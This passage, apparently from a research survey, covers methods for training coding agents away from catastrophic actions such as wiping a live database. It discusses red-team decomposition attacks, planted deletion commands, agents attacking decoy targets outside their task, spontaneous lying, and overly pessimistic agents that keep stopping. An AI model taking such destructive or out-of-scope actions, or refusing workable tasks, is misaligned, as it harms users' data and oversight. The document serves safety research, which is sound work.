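### Q-SFT

In earlier comparisons on language tasks, supervised fine-tuning often did better than Q-learning. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, suspect that this is partly because Q-learning usually adds a new output layer with random weights and so discards what the model already knows about likely text. Their method stores the values in the model's existing token probabilities. If the target value of the recorded action $a_D$ is $w$, between 0 and 1, the loss is

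$$L=-w\log p(a_D)-\frac{1-w}{|\mathcal A|-1}\sum_{a\ne a_D}\log p(a),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. A good action keeps most of the weight, and a bad one passes its weight in equal shares to all the others. The final policy multiplies the probability from a separate imitation model by $e^{c\,p(a)}$.

WebShop is a simulated shopping site that scores how well a purchase matches the request. A GPT-2 model trained this way averaged 0.63 on it, compared with 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.57 for an earlier value-based method. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, models trained this way completed 19% of cleaning tasks and 18% of cooling tasks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none.

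For a planted deletion with a value of 0, however, the push on its logit is again its own probability $p$. The final multiplier hardly changes either, because $e^{c\,p}$ is already about 1 when $p$ is one in a million.

The severity of a disaster is also hard to express, because the method needs values between 0 and 1. If success is worth 1, a useless action 0 and a disaster −1,000, rescaling puts the disaster at 0, the useless action at 0.999 and success at 1. The agent then has almost no reason to prefer success to a useless action.

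### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same caution to learning from preference pairs. They argue that the KL penalty behind DPO is too weak to stop a policy from favouring responses that the data doesn't cover. They add a chi-squared penalty, which averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself, whereas KL averages its logarithm. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 10% adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to this average. Kumar and colleagues show that conservative Q-learning implicitly applies a penalty of the same form, measured against the behaviour policy.

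The change to DPO takes one line. Wherever DPO has the logarithm of the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the new loss has

$$\phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho,$$

with a limit on how large the resulting margin can get. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under KL can raise an action's probability by a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the chi-squared term, the factor is at most about $1+R/\beta$.

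Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four actions. The reference model takes a familiar action, with reward 0.5, half the time. It takes two rare actions 5% of the time each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The remaining 40% of the time, it takes another action with reward 0. Suppose the dataset contains neither rare action, so training has no data to distinguish them and happens to favor the worthless one. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's policy takes the worthless rare action 94% of the time, compared with 26% for the new method. DPO also makes the familiar action less likely than it was under the reference model, a case of likelihood displacement, while the new method makes it more likely. Adding an imitation loss to DPO does not fix the problem in their construction.

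This protects against a rare action becoming common, but does little to make a known bad action rarer. In the earlier disk-space pair, suppose training reaches a margin of 10 and raises the chosen action's probability from 0.2 to 0.97. Under DPO, that rise contributes 1.6 of the margin, and the deletion has to become about 4,500 times less likely to make up the rest. Under the new loss, the rise contributes 5.4, and the deletion becomes only about 36 times less likely. Further training would keep making the deletion less likely, but a developer who stopped at the same margin would get much less suppression than under DPO.

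### Agents trained offline in 2026

Yang and colleagues say that value-based methods are largely unexplored in language-model training. Two recent systems for agents use ideas from offline reinforcement learning but don't estimate a value for each tool call.

*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on a single batch of its own attempts to use GitHub, Notion and the database program PostgreSQL. For each attempt, a language model wrote a new instruction describing what the agent had achieved. Each action received credit according to how much it and its result helped a reference model predict that instruction. Qwen3-32B was then trained to imitate the actions in proportion to their credit. Its average task completion rose from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 12.3% when training kept only attempts that an automatic judge approved.

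Lyu and colleagues set negative credits to zero, so their method never penalizes an action. The rewritten instructions could make this problem worse for accidental deletions. If an agent dropped a table by mistake, the new instruction might well be to drop that table, and the deletion would earn high credit as the right response. That would be valid training for users who ask for a deletion, but the training example would no longer show that this user hadn't asked for one.

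*HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small controller around it. At each step, the controller chooses among seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. It learns by imitating recorded choices, and the weight on each choice grows exponentially with the attempt's score. Quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on customer-service tasks adapted from the benchmark τ-bench and by 13.2 on adapted database tasks.

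Choosing among seven operations is far easier to learn than choosing among all possible commands, and the controller could learn to check before calling a tool. But it decides only whether the agent should call a tool, not which command to run, so it can't tell a safe deletion from a disastrous one. Yi and Song also acknowledge that it cannot directly learn strategies absent from its data. Because the training weights are always positive, the controller still learns to imitate disastrous attempts in the data a little.

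### Unfamiliar commands and dangerous ones

Offline methods treat an action's absence from the data as a warning sign. This sign is weak for a coding agent because almost every project has its own file names and commands, so most of the exact tool calls the agent needs will be new but harmless.

The number of possible actions is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different twenty-token tool calls, too many to compute the log-sum-exp over whole calls. ILQL avoids this by estimating values one token at a time. But its values reflect roughly the best recorded way to continue, so if the data contains useful deletions of temporary folders, the opening `rm -rf` keeps a high value even where some continuations are disastrous. The value then drops only when the agent writes a dangerous path. Averaging over the recorded continuations would lower the value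 earlier, but it would also discourage the useful deletions.

Training also takes considerable resources. ILQL needs three networks during training, and Cao and colleagues list the overhead of a learned value model as one reason such methods fit language models poorly. Ritter and colleagues avoid the extra network by estimating one value per prompt from a group of rollouts, but this gives no estimate for an action that appears in none of the rollouts.

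This caution can also make an agent useless. "Ask the user" and "stop here" are possible in nearly every situation, so a dataset is likely to contain many examples of them, and the agent can estimate their values reliably. It lacks such examples for an unfamiliar but correct command, so a pessimistic agent may keep asking or stopping. Excessive pessimism is also a known problem in simulated control tasks. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces it by learning from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy.

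These methods don't necessarily make an agent too cautious to act. They fall back on the behavior in their dataset, so if it mostly shows competent engineers doing the work, the cautious choice is to do the work too. Excessive caution is most likely when a developer adds many safety examples that all end in a question or a refusal.

### Adding labelled disasters

Labelled examples give the value function something that absence from the data can't: evidence that this particular action is bad. Suppose a share $f$ of the recorded actions in the disk-space situation are planted deletions with reward $r$, and the task ends there. The squared error in conservative Q-learning pushes the deletion's value down by

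$$f\,\big(Q-r\big).$$

The update toward $r$ does not depend on how likely the model is to delete the database. It is large while the estimate is far from $r$ and falls to zero when the estimate reaches $r$, so a more severe penalty gives a lower final value. This is close to what a developer would want for a rare catastrophic action.

The conservative penalty, however, raises the value of every recorded action, and the planted deletion is now one of them. Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

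$$Q=r+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\pi}{f}\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the deletion's softmax probability under the learned values. With $r=-10$, $f=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a safe alternative worth 0, the deletion's value settles at about −9 instead of −10. A developer can avoid the error by leaving planted examples out of the penalty's second term.

A larger mistake, in methods such as ILQL that combine values with an imitation model, is to train the imitation model on all the data, including the planted examples. The imitation model then deletes the database 10% of the time in this situation, before the values are applied. A value gap of 10 with $c=1$ divides the odds by about 22,000, which leaves a probability of about one in 200,000. The original model deleted the database one time in a million, so the safety data has made the disaster five times more likely. If the planted examples train only the value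 function, and the imitation model keeps its original rate, the probability is about one in 22 billion.

That figure assumes that the value function is accurate for the command the agent is considering, which will rarely be identical to a planted one. An error of 3 in the estimated value changes the probability by a factor of 20. The network also has to learn what made the planted command disastrous. If every deletion in its training data has a large penalty, it may also undervalue deleting temporary files, so the data needs to include harmless deletions with ordinary rewards.

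## Where do examples of catastrophic actions come from?

Developers can get labelled examples of catastrophic actions from several sources. A red team can provoke one, a weaker model can take one by mistake, an editor can write one into a good transcript, or the developer can prompt the target model (the one they want to correct) to produce one. The source affects how probable the action is under the target model, and therefore how strongly each loss changes the model. It also affects whether the example resembles anything that could happen to a user.

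A developer can run the target model over the text once to get the probability of the call given everything before it. This is more useful here than the probability of the whole transcript, which is a poor guide because small differences between two models multiply over thousands of tokens.

### Red-team transcripts and real incidents

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) starts from a harmful goal, such as running `rm -rf /root`, which deletes the administrator's home directory. It splits the goal into requests that each look harmless and has the base agent carry them out over several turns. The pipeline then cuts the transcript just before the agent responds to the last request and pairs what remains with an audited safe action for the model to imitate. The method doesn't penalise any actions, but whenever the base agent's own response to the last request was harmful, that response could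 serve as the rejected half of a preference pair. If the attack often works, that response is also fairly probable under the model.

*COMPASS* (2026) builds preference pairs from attacks for agents that search the web. It finds the first risky step in a red-team transcript, keeps everything before it, and has the base model replace the unsafe action with a safe one in the same format.

Red-team data has a weakness: its situations differ from those of accidents like the Codex deletions. In those deletions, nobody was trying to trick the agent, and refusing would have been wrong because the users wanted the cleanup done. Transcripts of accidents are scarcer. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark made by editing existing transcripts, starts from every transcript in an earlier collection, R-Judge, in which the risk arose without an attacker. There are 157 of these transcripts, and 48 concern programming.

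Real incidents come from situations in which an agent actually took a catastrophic action. If the current model caused the incident, it also wrote the text, and the action was probable enough to happen at least once. But there are few real incidents, and the next model may not make the same mistake in the same words. An incident is probably most useful as the basis for a training task with a disposable home folder, where the current model can make the mistake itself.

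Developers may also want to keep some incidents out of training so that they can test on them. After an incident that involved the AI platform Hugging Face and centred on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets outside the assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not built training environments to match this test, so the result is some evidence that the effect of that training generalised. The test could not have measured this if OpenAI had trained on the incident itself.

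### Weaker and less careful models

Another option is to run a more error-prone model on the same tasks and keep its catastrophic actions as examples. One preference dataset pools the behaviour of 27 models in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools.

Weaker models are more destructive in some tests but not in others. When OpenAI tested whether models overwrite user changes, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its family, failed 27% of the time, compared with 19% for the mid-sized Terra and 17% for the larger Sol. But in a later test in simulated workplaces, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and the two smaller models in 2.4%. This could be because a more capable agent gets further into a task and so has more opportunities to break something.

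An older model may be a better source of examples. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions under the same workplace conditions. At Sol's rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about 29 examples of destructive actions, which Astra hardly ever takes. However, these tests deliberately include ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources.

Many of a weaker model's failures, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or getting a query's syntax wrong, are useless as negative examples because the target model would never make them. A weaker model also tends to make mistakes earlier, so by the time it deletes something, the transcript is in a state the target would seldom reach. A developer can avoid this by letting the target write the transcript up to the decision and asking the weaker model only for the next action.

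The two models may still write the same tool call differently, and DPO can then lower its loss by learning the format. Chen and Yuille had this problem even though the target model wrote their negatives. They discard any candidate that differs from the expert's action only in formatting. They also write both actions of a pair in the same format, and vary that format during training. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with their method reached 41.4% success, compared with 21.7% after imitation alone and 40.0% with GRPO. Their negatives were ordinary mistakes, but the same precautions would matter more for a planted deletion written by another model.

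### Edited transcripts

Editing good traces lets the developer choose what goes wrong. In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used a model to damage good tool traces in systematic ways. Some damaged traces omit a necessary tool or use an unsuitable one. Others contain contradictions or lead to an unsafe answer. Each damaged trace is the rejected half of a preference pair, and a good trace for the same input is the chosen half. The dataset has 18,654 pairs.

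The "tools" in this dataset are reasoning steps that a vision-language model writes before answering a question about an image, so a wrong call doesn't destroy anything. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 53.2 to 86.3 over three stages of training (imitation, DPO and GRPO), but this overall gain doesn't show how much the damaged traces contributed.

Several pipelines insert risks into full agent transcripts. According to *DRAFT* (2026), AuraGen (Huang et al., 2025) writes a harmless transcript, injects a risk of a chosen category and difficulty, then filters the results with a reward model. For each transcript, *AgentDoG* (2026) randomly picks a source of risk, a type of failure and a consequence from a list, then constructs a matching task and chain of tool calls using a pool of more than 10,000 tools. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), adds categories for coding agents,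 including destructive changes to a workspace and unsafe shell commands. *JANUS* (2026) simulates all tool results so that generating catastrophic examples does no real damage, and uses a reviewing model to discard transcripts that don't show the intended risk.

These four pipelines mainly supply data for guard models, which judge another agent's behaviour. A guard should recognise danger in any agent's transcript, so it doesn't matter much if a generator invented the whole transcript. An agent, however, has to change what it does at a particular moment, so it is better to start from the target model's own transcript and alter one call. Everything leading up to the mistake is then text the model would have written.

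### One edit to a database transcript

Suppose a user asks an agent to reset the `orders` table in a staging database, a practice copy of the live system. The variables `STAGING_URL` and `PROD_URL` hold the addresses of the staging and live databases. The agent correctly empties the staging table, then loads a file of 1,200 test orders that reuse the old order numbers. An editor then changes `STAGING_URL` to `PROD_URL` in one command, so that the command acts on the live database.

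| Step | Original transcript | What would follow from the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Empty the staging table, then load the test data | The same |
| Call | `psql "$STAGING_URL" -c "DELETE FROM orders"` | `psql "$PROD_URL" -c "DELETE FROM orders"` |
| Output | `DELETE 1187` | `DELETE 4816233` |
| Call | `psql "$STAGING_URL" -f test_orders.sql` | Perhaps the same, if the agent ignores the number |
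| Output | `COPY 1200` | An error about duplicate order numbers |
| Final message | The staging table holds 1,200 fresh test orders | The original message would be false |

The edited command deletes the company's live orders. The number of deleted rows in the output has to change, so the editor must either invent a believable number or run the command on a copy of the production database. The next step also fails, because the staging table is still full and rejects the duplicate order numbers. A competent agent would investigate the error and might well discover what it had done, so none of the agent's later reasoning in the original transcript fits any more.

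The reasoning before the call should stay as it was. The edited example then shows an agent that means to empty the staging table but types the wrong name, which is close to what happened in the Codex deletions. If the editor rewrote the plan to mention production, the example would show an agent that chose to wipe live data, which the target model is probably far less likely to do.

It is usually best to end the transcript at the edited call. The editor then doesn't have to invent outputs, and this avoids contradictions that would reveal the edit. More importantly, the agent may behave well after a disaster. If it notices the 4.8 million rows, stops and tells the user, a loss that penalises the whole transcript makes that honesty less likely too. A long ending also weakens the training signal on the mistake itself, because DPO can increase its margin by making the ending slightly less likely,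 without changing the probability of the variable name.

The aftermath is still useful as a separate example. A developer could start a transcript just after the deletion and train the agent to stop, report the mistake and look for a backup. Some harm has no single tool call where the transcript could be cut, such as when an agent gradually widens its own permissions.

An edit can also fail to produce a catastrophic action. If `PROD_URL` belongs to a read-only account, the command returns an error and no data is lost. The same command would be correct if the user had asked to empty the production table. The label therefore depends on facts elsewhere in the transcript, which someone has to check.

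### The target model under a different prompt

The target model can generate its own negative examples. A developer adds an instruction to be careless, or to use the production database, collects the resulting transcripts and deletes the instruction before training. If the instruction raises the probability of the catastrophic call from one in a million to one half, it takes two attempts on average to get an example. The model would have written most of the example's tokens anyway, and only a few, such as the variable name, account for most of the difference in probability.

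Xu and colleagues use the same method to produce good behaviour. They give the model a detailed prompt listing which reasoning steps to use and in what order, then leave the prompt out of the training data, so the model learns to behave as though the prompt were there.

An instruction to behave badly tends to leave traces in the transcript. A model that reasons before acting may write that the user wants it to be reckless, which makes no sense once the instruction is removed. It may also overact or refuse. A developer has to filter out such transcripts, and those that remain could be an odd sample. PPO and GRPO would also discard most of the rest if the training code divided by the call's probability under the instruction, because the call's importance ratio would be two in a million.

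A gentler approach is to remove a precaution. By default, OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. In the workplace tests, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases without the policy and 0.0% with it. A developer could collect the failures from runs without the policy, put the policy back into those transcripts and use them as negative examples. Nobody would have told the model to misbehave, so its reasoning would need less cleaning. OpenAI reports the two rates as test results and doesn't describe training on the failures in this way.

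### Two decisions from one saved state

If an environment can return to an earlier state, researchers can observe the consequences of different actions instead of inventing them. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in simulated environments that can save and restore their state. At selected points in the model's attempts, they sampled two decisions from the model and let it continue from each, starting from the same restored state. A program then checked whether each attempt achieved what the user asked for. The decision that led to success was labeled as chosen and the other as rejected, and DPO trained only on the turns where the two attempts differed. This produced 1,150 pairs.

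Before DPO, the model had learned from 30,395 successful transcripts, which accounted for most of its improvement.

| Benchmark | Original model | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4 (tool calls over several turns) | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas (tasks across many tools) | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

A gain of two or three points is respectable for so few pairs. But because the model supplies both decisions in each pair, the method has the same sampling problem as on-policy training. If the model makes a destructive deletion once in a million decisions, the chance that one appears among the 2,300 decisions in 1,150 pairs is 0.23%. The checking program mostly tests whether the requested change took place, so an agent that completed the task and also dropped an unrelated table could pass unless somebody had written a check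 for that.

A developer can plant the deletion in one of the branches. The environment would then return the true number of deleted rows, and comparing the databases afterwards would confirm the damage. Such environments need fewer computing resources than they used to. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes simulated ones that need about a hundredth of the memory and start-up time of ordinary containers, so a standard 8-core machine can run more than 10,000 at once. However, a simulation only reproduces the consequences its designers thought of, and the home-folder deletions are a reminder that designers miss some.

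### Near-misses and absurd disasters

An editor could also have replaced the staging command with one that wipes the entire disk, which would do more damage but probably make a less useful training example.

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested how much the plausibility of a wrong answer matters. They trained two copies of Mistral-7B on grade-school science questions, one on correct answers and one on wrong ones. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first copy's and picked the option with the highest result. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and adding the second copy raised it to 81%. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added almost 15 percentage points.

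They then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a plausible wrong answer was "salt water", one of the options. An irrelevant answer came from another science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different benchmark. The plausible answers helped most. The copy trained on correct answers had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, so there was more left to learn about those. Even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%, which suggests that absurd examples can be useful too.

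This is fairly indirect evidence about agents. The second copy learned to make wrong answers *more* likely, and nothing made them less likely in a model that writes text. The combined system can't easily generate text, so every test was multiple choice.

A simple calculation gives another reason to expect the same pattern with DPO. Suppose a command's score is a weighted sum of its features, and training changes the weights. The staging and production commands differ in one feature, whether the data is live or test. The disk-wiping command differs from the safe one in that feature and four others, including the program it calls and whether it is related to the task. DPO changes the weights of all the differing features equally and slows down as the margin between the two commands' scores grows. If training stops at a margin of 10, the live-data feature accounts for all 10 in the staging and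 production pair, but only 2 in the disk-wiping pair. On a new pair that differs only in live against test data, training on the first pair reduces the odds of choosing the live database by a factor of 22,000, and training on the second reduces them by a factor of about 7.

Near-misses are especially prone to likelihood displacement because the responses are so similar. Training on them can also teach a model too broad a lesson, such as avoiding `DELETE FROM orders` even on test data. To address this, *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model, generates two safe continuations from the same beginning as each unsafe one, plus a separate harmless transcript that uses the same tool.

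### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI instead changed the situations its coding agents met in training so that the model would make destructive mistakes itself, and no red team or editor had to write the commands. It had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits in the middle of a task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a second model played the user during reinforcement learning and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received a reward if it did not revert them.

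The practice began earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describe the same training. The table also includes later results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The last two columns show results from long tasks in which the agent has to undo its own changes while leaving the user's alone.

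| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work in long tasks | Undoes its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
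| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The rise from 0.66 to 0.90 is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the simulated user, because OpenAI published no comparison with and without it and the models differ in many other ways. The biggest jump, to 0.88, came with the third model to receive this training. At that point, OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user. The extra cautious prompts that OpenAI used in tests before GPT-5.6 may also have raised the scores from those tests. On a measure that also requires a correct solution to the task, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

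GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the standard test, but on long tasks where it also had to undo its own work, it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases. Learning to leave the user's edits alone during a task evidently didn't teach it to tell those edits from its own afterwards. OpenAI responded by adding that situation to the training of GPT-5.4, which preserved the user's work in 53% of cases. So each situation seems to need some training of its own, at least for models of that generation. GPT-6 Astra's clean record in the workplace tests may mean that this has changed, but those tests differ from the ones in the table.

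Simulated situations provide enough examples of a mistake while the model still makes it often. GPT-5-Codex failed 34% of the time on the standard test, and at that rate 99.9% of GRPO groups of sixteen runs would contain at least one failure. That share falls to 87% at a failure rate of 12%, and to 0.16% at a rate of one in 10,000. To reduce the rate further, a developer has to find a situation that provokes the mistake more often or insert the mistake into the run directly.

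## Does the model learn to avoid the action or to spot unfamiliar text?

When every rejected transcript comes from a red team or another model, the wording and formatting predict the label just as reliably as the dangerous action does. Training can then lower the loss just by making that unfamiliar style less likely, and the model may still take the catastrophic action when writing in its own style.

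Suppose a developer pairs safe commands from the target model with deletions from a red-team model, and the two styles differ $k$ times as strongly as safe and dangerous commands do. Style can easily be the stronger signal. It shows in the reasoning, the comments, the order of the flags and the quotation marks, whereas the danger may lie in a single path. In a simple linear model, DPO changes the weight on each feature in proportion to how much the two halves of the pair differ in it. If the weight on danger changes by $c$, the weight on style changes by $ck$, and the margin grows by

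$$c\cdot 1+ck\cdot k=c\,(1+k^2).$$

Danger therefore supplies only $1/(1+k^2)$ of the margin. With $k=3$ and a margin of 10, danger supplies 1 and style supplies 9. When the model writes in its own style, the odds of the deletion against the safe command fall by a factor of 2.7. The odds of writing a harmless command in the red team's style fall by a factor of about 8,000. A developer who tested the model on new transcripts from the same red team would see the full factor of 22,000 and conclude that the training had worked.

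If another model wrote everything before the dangerous call, cutting the transcript there means that both continuations in the pair follow the same unfamiliar text. The model being trained then can't use that text's style to tell them apart, but it might still learn to avoid the deletion only after text of that kind.

### Preference data from several models

The most relevant training experiment is on chat models. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 general and safety examples. They then ran DPO on pairs built in seven different ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

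| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, average | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from an existing dataset | Target model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's | Target model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Target model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Existing dataset, preferred by people | Existing dataset, rejected by people | 26% | 4–41% |
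| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Target model's own best | Target model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model ranked the responses in the rows with a "best" and a "worst". Using the target model's own responses gave the lowest attack success for all six models. This advantage seems specific to safety, because when Wang, Chen and colleagues built the pairs from general prompts instead, average scores on ordinary benchmarks differed by at most two percentage points between recipes.

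They attribute the failures to the model learning a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, but it fell slowly when the target model wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses. A linear classifier trained to tell chosen responses from rejected ones separated GPT-4o's responses from the target's almost perfectly, but its scores for the target's own best and worst responses overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. They suggest that the model learns superficial patterns if the classifier separates the responses too easily, and that the safety signal is too weak if the classifier can hardly separate them.

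The large differences in attack success have another possible explanation. The three worst recipes labelled GPT-4o's response as better only because GPT-4o wrote it, without comparing the two responses for safety. The target model had already had some safety training, so it may often have refused as well, and some pairs would then have taught it to make its own refusals less likely. Attack success was only 26% with the pairs labelled by people, even though both responses in those pairs came from other models, so text from other models doesn't seem to ruin training by itself.

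The choice of judge also affects the ranking. By a cruder keyword-based measure, the best-and-worst-of-eleven recipe was the safest or tied for safest in all six models, ahead of the target's own responses. Fixed pairings with a stronger model did badly by both measures.

Wang, Chen and colleagues did not find out which superficial patterns the models had learned. Attack success was 51% with the human-preferred recipe. It was 49% when they equalised the average lengths of the two sides, 60% when they stripped out formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

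If a classifier can separate the rejected transcripts from the chosen ones, that is also ambiguous evidence of a shortcut. When every rejected transcript deletes a database and no chosen one does, the classifier can separate them perfectly by looking only for the deletion. A developer who trains on planted disasters should therefore expect the loss to collapse within a few steps even when the training works.

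The setting also differs from planted disasters because the foreign text was mostly on the chosen side, so a model that learns the shortcut starts to write more like GPT-4o, which someone might notice. Planted disasters put the foreign text on the rejected side. The model then learns to avoid a style it hardly ever uses, so its ordinary behaviour may barely change and the training would look harmless as well as effective.

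Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a similar comparison for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. In their safety pairs, the rejected response always came from the model itself. When the chosen response was a refusal written by a person, DPO raised the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. When they instead used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to get the model to write the refusal itself, neither problem appeared. They attribute the difference to the higher perplexity of the human refusals, meaning that the model assigned that text a lower probability.

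They give no figures, and their example suggests another cause. The human-written reply to a question about how to make a computer virus is only "I am sorry, but I cannot answer this question for now". The model's version explains what viruses do and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human reply would fit any question, so training on it could well make a model refuse more, whoever wrote it. For an agent, this is a reason to have the target model write the safe action too, and to make that action specific to the situation.

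### Can a model tell its own text from other text?

To use a style shortcut, the model must somehow represent the difference between its own text and someone else's. When asked directly whether they had written a text, most models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) scored below a 90% baseline, and most rarely answered yes. Their guesses about which of ten models had written it were close to random.

But a difference can affect training even if the model can't report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predicted the next token with more certainty (lower entropy) after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when every model had been told to write as the same character, such as a pirate. Training can also strengthen self-recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Panickssery and co-authors in which fine-tuning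 made models very good at picking out their own outputs. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that another group found that a chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text, while the base model did poorly. That group could also make the model claim or deny authorship by adjusting its internal activations.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closest to separating style from content. They asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation. The text argued for or against the model's usual answer, and was either in the model's own style or reworded by another model. Finally, they checked whether the model returned to its usual answer, and asked it whether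 it had written everything itself.

Foreign wording mainly affected whether the Claude models said they had written the text. It multiplied the odds that they would deny writing it by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, while an argument against the usual answer multiplied those odds by less than two. Gemini 3 Flash showed the reverse pattern. The models' answers depended on content. Across eight models, an argument against the usual answer multiplied the odds of rejecting the inserted position by 6.5 to 32, while foreign wording made little consistent difference.

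This is mildly encouraging, because the models' behavior depended on what the text argued for and hardly at all on who had written it. But nobody trained the models on the inserted text. The experiment shows that some models can detect style and content separately, so DPO could use either.

Agent transcripts contain many more cues. On transcripts from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from other models' better than any other model tested, but it was near chance on ordinary chats. Part of its success came from hidden formatting tags that the test software had accidentally put into another model's messages. Opus mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. If an editing tool left a similar trace in every planted disaster, DPO could easily lower the loss by training the model to spot the trace rather than avoid the action.

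Models can also take failure as a sign that a transcript is not their own. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a SWE-bench transcript as their own when it had succeeded. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted badly misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts, although they had no genuine examples of such behaviour by Opus for comparison. A well-behaved model might therefore treat an inserted catastrophic action as foreign however carefully an editor matches its style. But models almost never remarked on replaced turns when asked only to continue the conversation.

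### Detectors trained on other models' text

Researchers who train probes face a similar problem. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and its training examples often come from other models. If the probe learns to recognise those models' style instead of the behaviour it is meant to detect, it will fail on the model's own text.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) saw such a failure in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They trained lie detectors for Llama models on truthful and deceptive answers that people or leading commercial models had written. At the most sensitive settings, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers. They recommend training a detector on the model's own text whenever the detector will have to judge such text.

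Self-written examples may not be enough if they come from instructions to misbehave. In the same work, detectors almost perfectly identified lies that the model had been told to tell, but were at or near chance on lies it told unprompted, though the sample of those was small. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a smaller gap in Llama-3.1-70B, where a probe trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. When probes also had to identify the kind of lie, one trained on instructed lies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 92.5% for one trained on spontaneous lies. If the target model is prompted to be careless and the prompt is then deleted, the examples would therefore be in the model's own words, but its internal activity may differ from that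 in a real accident.

The best counter-evidence comes from agents. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant says something it knows to be false. They added text from elsewhere to the families of examples that include text the source model wrote, so that a probe could not use where the text came from as a shortcut. They also balanced the two labels exactly and controlled for length. Almost none of the text came from the models they later probed.

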